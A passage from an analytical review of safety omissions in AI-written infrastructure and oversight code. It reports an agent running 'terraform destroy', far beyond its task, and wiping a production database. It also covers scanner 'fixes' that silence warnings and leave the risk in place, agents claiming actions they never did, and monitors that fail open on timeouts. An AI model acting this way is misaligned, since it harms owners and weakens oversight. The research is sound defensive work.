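SecureVibe is encouraging evidence for the reward explanation, but Wang and colleagues left out the most useful comparison, a model trained on the same tasks with an ordinary reward for working code alone. Without that comparison, their results can't show whether the ordinary reward makes code less secure, or how much of the improvement came from extra practice.

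### Which explanations survive

Current models add much of the error handling they otherwise leave out when a sentence in the prompt asks for it, so the lack of a request explains a good deal of the omission. But a competent programmer checks for common failures without being told, and the missing request doesn't explain why models skip these checks by default. That default must come from the examples they learned from or the rewards they received in training.

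Models lack two kinds of knowledge. Names and library rules are easy to supply, and an agent can usually find them. An owner's intentions are harder to supply because often nobody has written them down. The security reminder in LSCBench did little to reduce the flaws that depended on those intentions.

Imitation explains copied flaws, and perhaps why some small models used try blocks about as often as people did. It is a weak explanation for why some newer models hide more errors than older ones.

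Of the four explanations, only the reward explanation predicts both missing handlers and hidden errors. It also fits the change between generations of models, but the evidence for it is still indirect. A fair test would train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with ordinary tests and once with tests that also make files, networks and databases fail, and then count the swallowed exceptions in new code. None of these studies ran such a test, although SecureVibe already has most of what is needed for one.

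## Infrastructure code written by models

With infrastructure as code, engineers declare servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool such as Terraform then creates them. Omissions work differently in these files. In an ordinary program, a missing error handler does no harm until an operation fails. In an infrastructure file, a missing setting takes effect as soon as someone applies the file, because a default fills the gap. This shortened Terraform example declares a database on Amazon's cloud service, AWS:

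```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t3.small"
  allocated_storage = 20
}
```

Terraform leaves encryption and deletion protection off unless the file turns them on. This database would therefore store its data unencrypted, and a single command could delete the database. It would still answer queries correctly, so an ordinary functional test would pass.

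Some defaults are safe. For example, an AWS security group, which acts as a firewall, blocks all incoming traffic until a rule allows it. To open a port to the whole internet, someone has to write a rule that admits the address range 0.0.0.0/0. Scanners report both missing encryption and open ports, so a count of their findings combines protections the model omitted with unsafe rules it added.

### GenIaC-SecBench and its human baseline

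*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) uses GenIaC-SecBench, an August 2026 benchmark of 100 deployment tasks, to compare models with people. Sixty tasks are simple and involve a single service, and 40 involve several connected parts. Nine models from six companies attempted the tasks in 12 configurations, which included running two of the models both with and without extra reasoning. They produced 1,196 of the 1,200 possible files, and the other four would have exceeded the model's maximum output.

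Three scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, searched every file for risky settings. Shaw ran the same scanners on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories and calculated a density for each file:

```
density = findings from all three scanners / resources declared in the file
```

Small files have more findings per resource (one declared item, such as a server or a storage bucket), whoever writes them. The human templates had 4.51 findings per resource in files with one resource and 1.10 in files with twenty or more. File size alone could therefore make one engineer look about four times as careless as an equally careful colleague. The human files averaged 5.31 resources, while the models declared about 3 in simple tasks and about 50 in complex ones, so Shaw compared only files of similar size.

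| Resources in the file | Model density relative to human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3–5 | 2.3 times |
| 6–10 | 1.8 times |
| 11–20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not significant) |

Overall, each configuration had 3.21 to 3.87 times the human density. Only the single-resource files had a ratio that high, so the overall result depends heavily on them.

That group may also contain counting errors. Shaw's software undercounts resources in the models' CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, finding an average of 0.90 and 1.15 per file, compared with 23.17 in Terraform. An undercount puts a file in too small a size group and inflates its density. Shaw therefore warns against comparing densities across formats. But the size-matched comparison covers 999 files, and the two formats other than CloudFormation and Kubernetes supplied only 956, so it must include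 some CloudFormation or Kubernetes files.

In Terraform alone, where the count is most reliable, model-written code averaged 4.60 findings per resource and human-written code averaged 2.75. The gap might well grow if the files were matched by size, since the models' files were about ten times as large.

The human templates are also an imperfect baseline. They were not written for the same tasks, and many are curated examples that may never have run in production. The findings are violations of scanner rules, which attackers may or may not be able to exploit. Of the findings with a severity rating, 18% were high or critical. Only 27% to 35% of the leading models' files were valid for their intended tool, so most of these insecure files would have needed repairs before deployment.

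### Prompts that asked for an insecure setting

The main weakness of GenIaC-SecBench is its prompts. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 specified something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a model that opened the port was following instructions. Another 33 specified a protective setting, such as a private storage bucket. Only 15 described just what the infrastructure should do, as a test of the models' defaults requires.

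The first version of the paper wrongly described all the prompts as functional. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found the mistake by checking the released data, and Shaw corrected the paper. Chauhan sorted the prompts by slightly different rules, and the two classifications agree on 75 of the 100.

| What the prompt asked for | Prompts (Shaw / Chauhan) | Ratio to human density, Shaw's classification | Ratio, Chauhan's classification |
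|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 52 / 49 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protective setting | 33 / 41 | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Function only | 15 / 10 | 4.01 | 2.50 |
| All prompts | 100 / 100 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The gap for the functional prompts is 4.01 or 2.50 times, depending on whose classification of the prompts is used. Models do worst when prompts don't mention security under Shaw's classification, but best under Chauhan's. These ratios come from 149 or 103 files across 12 configurations. Shaw accepts that the benchmark can't isolate what models do by default.

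Compliance with insecure prompts doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Without those prompts, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human density under either classification. The models also exceeded the human density when the prompt asked for protection.

The prompts weaken Shaw's suspicion that the 12 configurations scored so alike because of a shared cause, such as permissive settings in the public code that all the models learned from. Models that receive the same request for an open port will tend to get the same finding, and the scores spread out once those prompts are removed.

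On the simple tasks, extra reasoning helped a little, cutting Claude Opus 4.6's density by 13.2%, while an instruction to think step by step made no significant difference. The model spent a median of only 29 tokens (short pieces of text) on reasoning per simple task, so this barely tested the effect of careful reasoning.

### Terraform with and without a request for security

A second August benchmark comes closer to measuring what models do by default. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 AWS tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each task had three versions. The first didn't mention security, the second added general guidelines such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and the third listed exact scanner rules with the settings they require.

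Each model had 170 attempts at each version, and the researchers scanned only the files that Terraform accepted as valid. The table shows how many files passed Trivy, meaning it found no problems of medium or higher severity.

| Model | Security not mentioned | General guidelines | Exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 |
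| WizardCoder-33B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the prompt didn't mention security, the three leading models produced only 11 passing files in total. With a few general guidelines they produced 231, so they could write most of the missing settings but left them out by default. The small open models, such as WizardCoder, hardly improved. GPT-5.4 did worse with the exact rules because its files became more elaborate and Trivy couldn't resolve some of the links between their parts.

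Half of the prompts also included a secure example file, which made little difference. Training on secure solutions wasn't enough in SecureVibe either.

These results don't show that models leave out more than people do, because Vargas and colleagues scanned no human-written files. Their pass mark is also strict, since a single finding fails the file. Checkov was stricter still, and none of the three leading models passed it when the prompt didn't mention security. Even when given the exact rules, Claude Opus 4 passed in only 31 of 134 valid files. But the most common Checkov failures were buckets that didn't send event notifications or had no copy in another region, and many safe buckets need neither.

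The researchers then gave the models the scanners' reports and asked for corrected files. The share of GPT-5.4's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. Checkov scores improved less, perhaps because Checkov's rules often require new parts such as a logging system.

### Repairs that silence the warning

A code change can clear a scanner's warning without removing the danger. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models on 96 Terraform repairs each, 68 in code from public projects and 28 in code where the researchers had planted a defect. For each repair, the model received the file, one warning from the scanner Checkov, and a request for the smallest possible fix.

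| Model | Targeted warning removed | No warnings left in the file | "Deceptive" fixes among 14 from public projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.3% | 10.4% | 10 (71.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 8.3% | 9 (64.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 12.5% | 8 (57.1%) |

The low figures in the middle column are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the prompt included an instruction to leave unrelated parts of the file alone.

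The last column comes from a closer inspection. Where Terraform could produce a plan, its preview of what it would change, people compared the plan with the original and judged the repair. A "deceptive" fix removes the warning and leaves the danger in place. The researchers had no evidence that the models meant to deceive anyone. In one pattern they describe, the model splits a broad permission into two:

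```hcl
statement {
  actions   = ["s3:GetObject"]
  resources = ["arn:aws:s3:::reports/*"]
}
statement {
  actions   = ["s3:*"]
  resources = ["*"]
}
```

The upper statement allows a program to read files in one bucket, which is reasonable. The lower one allows every storage action on every bucket in the account, so the upper one doesn't limit the program's access.

There are good reasons to doubt the rate of deceptive fixes, which is based on only 14 cases per model. For Gemini, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 88%. None of the three models made a deceptive fix to a planted defect. Alsaid and colleagues also added enough supporting set-up for more of the public code to produce a plan, then judged 31 further Gemini repairs and found no deceptive ones. That brings Gemini's total to 10 deceptive fixes in 45 repairs to public code, or 22%.

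Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involve a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, and sources disagree about what that rule checks. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a ban on permissions that cover every resource, while Vargas and colleagues list it as a rule about flow logging, which records a network's traffic. If Vargas and colleagues are right, the nine repairs may have resolved the warning properly and left alone a permission the rule doesn't cover. Those cases need to be rechecked before anyone relies on the rate.

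### Infrastructure changes in real projects

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests from public projects. They paired agents' Terraform changes with human ones from the same repository, usually made within about a week of each other. In 2,645 pairs that changed AWS configurations, agents and people were about equally likely to introduce at least one of six faults (10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones).

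The six faults concern waste and upkeep, such as oversized servers or too many resources in a single file. They don't include missing encryption or open ports, so the result doesn't contradict Shaw. One of the two most common faults was not storing Terraform's state remotely. The state is Terraform's record of the real resources it manages, and if it exists only on one computer, Terraform on another computer has no record of them.

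Agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's in the full sample, which gives reviewers more to check. Maintainers were also 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge a pull request that openly came from an agent than a human change of the same type in the same repository.

### Health checks, limits and shutdown

Infrastructure files also determine what happens when a program hangs, uses too much memory or has to stop. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, takes these instructions from a file called a manifest. This is part of one:

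```yaml
spec:
  terminationGracePeriodSeconds: 60
  containers:
    - name: shop
      image: shop:1.4
      resources:
        limits: {memory: 256Mi, cpu: 500m}
      readinessProbe:
        httpGet: {path: /ready, port: 8080}
      livenessProbe:
        httpGet: {path: /alive, port: 8080}
```

The limits stop one program from using up a machine's memory or processor time. The probes are regular health checks. Kubernetes stops sending requests to a container that keeps failing its readiness probe, and restarts one that keeps failing its liveness probe.

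Graceful shutdown depends on both the manifest and the program. To stop a container, Kubernetes sends the program a termination signal, waits 30 seconds by default, and then kills it. A program that needs 50 seconds to finish its work will lose some of it unless the manifest allows more time. More time won't help if the program ignores the signal. A test for safe shutdown therefore has to check both the manifest and the program.

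Few studies have measured any of this in AI-written files.

| Safety path | What can happen without it | Measurements in generated files |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks | A hung program keeps receiving requests | One small test |
| Resource limits | One program starves the others on its machine | One small test and a study of 2023 files |
| Termination handling | Unfinished work is lost | None found |
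| Deletion protection | One command deletes a database | None found |

*Manifest Test Assessment* (2026), a small test, asked 16 models to write a Kubernetes manifest for the web server nginx. Given a plain request, one model replied with a web page. Of the other 15, eight included health checks and seven included resource limits. When the prompt asked for a setup suitable for production, 15 of the 16 included both, and the other put its health checks under a heading that Kubernetes doesn't recognise.

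These are single answers to one request, with no human-written manifests for comparison. The test's judgments are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 both left out limits and health checks, but Claude was praised for "appropriate restraint" while GPT-5.4 was criticized for ignoring production needs. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026), a study of Kubernetes misconfigurations, is stricter and recommends both a liveness and a readiness probe for every container.

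Health checks can also cause failures. *Signalling Health for Improved Kubernetes Microservice Availability* (2025) cites an incident at the delivery company DoorDash, where readiness probes failed because another service that the containers called had slowed down, even though the containers themselves weren't at fault. Counting probes is therefore as poor a measure of safety as counting try blocks.

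Half of the production answers failed to run, mostly because the model had added security restrictions that stopped nginx from starting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake even with the plain request, which hadn't asked for any restrictions. An agent that could start the container would probably have noticed the failure.

Older evidence on resource limits comes from *Does Generative AI Generate Smells Related to Container Orchestration?* (Zhang, Meredith and colleagues, 2024), which scanned just under 100 manifests that ChatGPT had written for developers, collected in July and August 2023. The most common faults were missing processor settings and missing memory settings, each found in 35.8% of the manifests. This study had no human baseline either.

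No published study appears to measure whether generated manifests allow enough time for shutdown, or whether the programs inside them respond to the termination signal. The notes on Claude Opus 4.7's production answer in *Manifest Test Assessment* mention a command to run before shutdown, but the test didn't score it. Barrak and colleagues tried to flag pull requests that would destroy stored data, but their validation sample contained only three, too few to show whether the flag was reliable.

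### A deleted production database

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted an online course platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of students' work. Nolan (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Alexey Grigorev, the platform's engineer, gives more detail in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

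Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had just changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process.

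He then asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted everything in the old state file.

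| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Separate setups for the two sites | Claude recommended this, and Grigorev rejected it |
| State file stored remotely | Grigorev had left the file on his old computer |
| Human review of Terraform's plan | Grigorev let Claude run the commands itself |
| A deletion limited to the duplicates | Claude swapped the state file and ran a command that deleted everything in it |
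| Deletion protection on the database | Absent until Grigorev added it afterwards |
| Backups independent of the database | Absent until Grigorev added them afterwards |

Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an automatic approval option, which skips that step, but doesn't show who chose it. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

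Grigorev takes the blame, and he was responsible for most of the missing safeguards. But Claude was also at fault for using a command far broader than its task without checking what the state file contained. Nolan traces the deletion to a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, which understates Claude's role. That mistake only created duplicates, and Grigorev had already caught it when Claude ran the command.

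The case is poor evidence that agents leave safety settings out of the code they write. The harm came from a command Claude ran, and scanning the Terraform files beforehand wouldn't have revealed it. The configuration did omit deletion protection, and AWS would have refused to delete the database if it had been on. But the platform was already running before this session, and Grigorev doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote its configuration.

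Nolan also reports a dispute over outages at Amazon. Internal documents originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one involved AI and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread. Without seeing the changes, nobody outside the company can tell whether AI-written code lacked a safeguard or an engineer gave a tool too much freedom.

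## Monitors, audit logs and agent software written with AI help

Oversight tooling is software that watches, logs, limits or evaluates AI agents. A monitor might rate each command an agent tries to run and alert a person to the risky ones. Faults in such software are easy to miss. A working monitor raises hardly any alerts on most days, so people may not notice when a broken one raises none. By contrast, if a bank's website shows the wrong balance, a customer will eventually complain.

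The effect of a missing error handler depends on how the monitor connects to the agent. If an uncaught exception crashes the monitor, an agent that has to wait for a rating before each action also stops. The system fails closed, which is inconvenient but safe. If the monitor instead reads a copy of the agent's actions in a separate process, the system fails open, and the agent continues unmonitored.

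### A monitor that times out

In this example, a model rates the risk of each action from 0 to 1:

```python
def check(action):
    try:
        risk = scorer.rate(action, timeout=5)
    except TimeoutError:
        return "no alert"
    return "alert" if risk > 0.8 else "no alert"
```

Suppose the agent attempts 10,000 actions a day and 2% of the calls to the scorer time out. The function then returns "no alert" for 200 unchecked actions. If 0.5% of actions should trigger an alert, the monitor raises about 49 a day instead of 50, and nobody would notice the difference amid normal daily variation.

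If the handler returned "hold" instead, the check would fail closed and 200 actions a day would wait for review. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take a person almost seven hours. Retrying each failed call once would leave only about four actions waiting (2% of 2% of 10,000) if the timeouts are independent, but in an outage the retries would fail too.

A team might reasonably let unscored actions through if each one is low-risk, but it should know how many there are. It can find out by subtraction:

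```
unscored = actions submitted − scores saved
         = 10,000 − 9,800 = 200
```

| On a timeout | Unscored actions that run | Actions that wait | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return "no alert" | 200 | 0 | 10,000 checked, 49 alerts |
| Return "no alert" and count unscored actions | 200 | 0 | 9,800 checked, 49 alerts, 200 unscored |
| Hold the action | 0 | 200 | 9,800 checked, 49 alerts, 200 waiting |

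The count of submitted actions should come from the software that carries them out, not from the monitor. A counter inside the timeout handler would miss every other kind of failure, and a counter anywhere in the monitor would stop if the monitor crashed.

The 200 unscored actions may also be riskier than average, because long, complicated actions probably take longer to rate and so time out more often. If 5% of the unscored actions should have triggered an alert, the monitor would raise 49 alerts a day and miss ten.

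### Failed reviews that counted as clean

Something very similar happened in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an experiment in which several models looked for planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Of 540 calls to models reviewing material they hadn't written, 14 failed. Five timed out or crashed, and nine returned output that the software couldn't read. The original scoring counted all 14 as reviews that had found no errors.

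Eight of the failures came from one group of 90 calls to the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results depended on how they were counted. Song was testing whether a reviewer does better without seeing the original request. Without the request, the model's F1 score, which combines errors found with false alarms, rose by 3.0 percentage points when failed calls were excluded but only 0.9 when they were counted as empty reviews.

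Song used Claude Code to write the analysis scripts, so a model may well have written the faulty scoring, though the paper doesn't say so. Claude Code also helped check the manuscript against the raw data, which led to the correction. The agent audit that left crashed checks out of its summary had much the same fault, but such a mistake does much less harm in a research experiment than in a live monitor.

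### How much oversight code AI writes

No company appears to have published the share of its monitoring software that AI writes, but GitHub used AI to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, as Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026. Such software usually contains some of the limits on what an agent may do, though the rewrite doesn't show how much of that code a model wrote unaided.

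Researchers who evaluate AI disclose more. Song is one example. In Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude proposed the design for a test of AI code reviewers, a Claude Code agent built it, and Claude was one of the reviewers tested. Parris, who developed the AIRA scanner, used coding agents to build software for governing AI systems.

Models therefore write at least some oversight code. Developers who rely on agents for most other programming probably don't write all of their monitors by hand, though this is an inference.

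No published study appears to compare AI-written and human-written oversight code, so any claim that models leave more gaps in monitors than people do has to rely on evidence about ordinary programs. Monitors contain many of the operations that cause trouble in ordinary programs, such as calls to remote services and writes to disk, but people who build monitors may test them more carefully than they would an ordinary web app.

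### Bugs in coding agents and agent frameworks

Two studies have catalogued faults in the software that turns a language model into an agent. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,864 user-filed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that the developers had closed by 12 December 2025. The most common root causes were errors in connecting to other services (21.4%) and faulty configuration (15.9%). The model's own reasoning and behaviour caused 10.0%.

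The study has no category for error handling, so the share of bugs that involve error handling is unknown. The closest root causes are tasks that ended in a timeout (121 bugs, 3.1%) and malformed input (74 bugs, 1.9%). Neither figure counts missing handlers, since a timeout may be the right response to a command that hangs. A quarter of the bugs fall under "Command Execution & Monitoring", but that category covers running and supervising commands, not oversight of the agent.

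The symptoms are more useful. Zhang and colleagues gave each bug a single symptom, and five of these concern what a user can know or control about the agent:

| What users reported | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A status message that didn't match the outcome | 151 | 3.9% |
| A claim to have done something that the tool hadn't done | 45 | 1.2% |
| An action without authorisation | 41 | 1.1% |
| Access to files that should have been off limits | 33 | 0.9% |
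| Missing or noisy logs | 27 | 0.7% |

Together they account for 297 bugs, or 7.7%. Some come from the model and others from the program around it. The researchers add that hidden errors in earlier commands caused many failures that users had blamed on the tool. If a command fails without a message, the model misses the failure too and plans its next step as though the command had worked. The researchers suggest that tools should mark their state as unreliable when they can't confirm it. The researchers worked from the written reports and didn't reproduce the bugs.

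The other study covers the frameworks and libraries that developers use to build agents. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sampled 385 faults from 40 popular Python projects and sorted them by type, symptom and root cause. In 45 cases the symptom was an unhandled exception. The paper gives this as 12.8%, which matches 45 out of 352, the total of its symptom counts. As a share of all 385 faults, it is 11.7%.

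An unhandled exception doesn't always mean someone forgot a handler. Shah and colleagues classified only 18 of the 45 cases as failures of exception handling. In the other 27, some other fault stopped the program, and a handler might only have hidden it.

Failure handling as a whole was a larger group, with 47 faults, including suppressed exceptions and recovery routines that didn't work. In one, the database tool MindsDB didn't report errors from a deletion, so a user could believe the data had been deleted when it hadn't. Only five faults concerned monitoring of the agent's execution. In one, the agent builder Langflow logged incorrect figures for its database activity.

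The low count of monitoring faults, five in 385, is weak evidence that monitoring code is in good shape, because bug trackers are a poor place to look for silent failures. People report crashes because crashes interrupt them, but they don't report an alert that never came. The same bias affects the 27 logging bugs in the study of coding tools, so both samples probably understate the faults that matter most for oversight.

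The two studies show that agent software often handles failures badly, but neither shows who wrote the faulty code, so they do not show whether AI authorship makes failure handling better or worse. Shah and colleagues chose projects that were active in June 2025, and some of the faults may be older than coding agents.

### Silent handlers in audit code

The only direct report about AI-written oversight code comes from one developer. Parris writes that coding agents kept adding silent exception handlers to the audit code of his AI governance software, across hundreds of functions. A handler of this kind might look like this:

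```python
try:
    audit_log.write(action)
except Exception:
    log.warning("audit entry not written")
run(action)
```

If the disk is full, the program loses the audit entry and runs the action anyway. A warning written to the same disk is lost too. A stricter version would leave out the try block, so that no action could run without an audit entry. A full disk would then stop every agent, and some operators would rather lose a few entries.

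Parris gives no separate count for audit code. His later scan of the largest system had no findings in the database layer or in the evidence module, which from its name should be close to the audit trail. He doesn't say who wrote those parts or whether someone had already repaired them. His comparison of public files, in which agents' code swallowed exceptions more often than people's, covered software of every kind.

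Ordinary logging offers some indirect evidence and allows a comparison with people. Ouatiti and colleagues found that in 45 of 77 projects, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. In 29 projects, agents changed it in a larger share. When agents did write log messages, they treated errors much as people do, putting a similar share of the messages inside try and catch blocks in most projects.

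The differences were in routine messages. People used the level meant for general information more often than agents did, and a closer look suggested that they wrote more confirmations such as "operation completed". An ordinary program can do without most of these, but an audit log consists largely of them because it is meant to record normal activity. If agents also write fewer confirmations in audit code, the logs will have gaps even when nothing goes wrong, but nobody has tested whether this happens.

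Agents also failed to follow most requests about logging, and people later made 72.5% of the repairs to agents' logging, mostly without mentioning the problem in review. Someone who already knows what a log should contain can make such repairs in an ordinary program, but an entry missing from a monitor's log may go unnoticed until an investigator needs it.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

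Teams increasingly have one model write code and another review it. How much the review adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let a be the chance that the author forgets to handle a timeout, b the chance that the reviewer overlooks it, and r the correlation between the two events:

```
chance that the flaw survives = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))
```

Suppose a and b are both 20%. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's (r = 0), the flaw survives in 4% of monitors. If they always coincide (r = 1), it survives in 20%, the same as with no review. With a correlation of 0.5, it survives in 12%, so the review removes only two-fifths of the flaws, compared with four-fifths at r = 0. Zietsman argues that the result approaches the worst case when a model reviews code from its own family, but under the formula this is true only if the correlation is close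 to 1.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. According to Song, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. These were mostly multiple-choice questions, which have few possible wrong answers. In the LSCBench security benchmark, however, different models secured different tasks, which suggests that one model could catch some of another's omissions.

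*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human inspection, concedes that a model may fail to flag the kind of weakness it tends to write. It adds that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, while a model may silently approve the change. Its main remedy is to require several agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree before a change is accepted. This works only if a reviewer that times out isn't counted as agreeing.

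Song's experiment measured how many more errors are found when the second reviewer is a different model. It used 30 pieces of material written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors, for a total of 150. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The mixed pair should have found about 96 if the two models' misses had been independent, so even models from different companies tended to miss some of the same errors.

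Independence did not account for all of the gain. On the material where every call had worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring could also have favoured it, because a program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English.

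The breakdown by type of error matters more for safety paths. It shows the share of planted errors that each reviewer found in an average review:

| Reviewer | Factual errors | Gaps in recoverability | Missing functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 19% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 34% | 21% |

All four models were much better at spotting false content than missing content. The material included tutorials and talks as well as code, and Song didn't test these differences for significance. But if the pattern holds for monitors, adding a different model would help less with omissions than the overall figures suggest, because every reviewer tends to miss them.

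Having a different model review the code can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming puzzles, then had each model review and correct both sets of answers without running them.

| Author | Passed with no review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
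| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's answers did not improve when it reviewed them itself, which fits the idea that a model misses the same errors when reviewing as when writing. But GPT-5.5 improved its own answers by almost 13 points, and when it reviewed Claude's, it broke 13 correct programs and repaired only three. In this test, the reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as its independence. The reviewers also had to submit a finished program, so a mistaken suspicion could break a correct answer, and a reviewer that only commented would do less damage.

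Model ability also made the difference in detecting a real bug in agent software. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused it to clear the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison 2026, citing Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic then ran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The report doesn't say who wrote the change.

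A reviewer who sees only the code cannot catch some gaps. Zietsman planted five bugs that broke published rules in fields such as aviation and medicine, and had four AI reviewers examine each one five times. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that jets and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught it every time, while Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule. All four reviewers missed one bug, a violation of a medical coding rule, in every attempt. Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, though Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were.

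Whether a timed-out check may count as a pass is also a rule that the code can't supply. Once the owner has decided, a short test can enforce it:

```python
def test_timeout_is_not_a_pass():
    scorer.rate = always_times_out
    assert check(action) == "hold"
```

The monitor from the start of this section fails this test regardless of who wrote it or which model reviewed it. But the test covers only timeouts, so someone still has to think of other failures, such as a full disk, an unreadable reply or a crashed process. The models in Song's experiment were worst at noticing what was missing.
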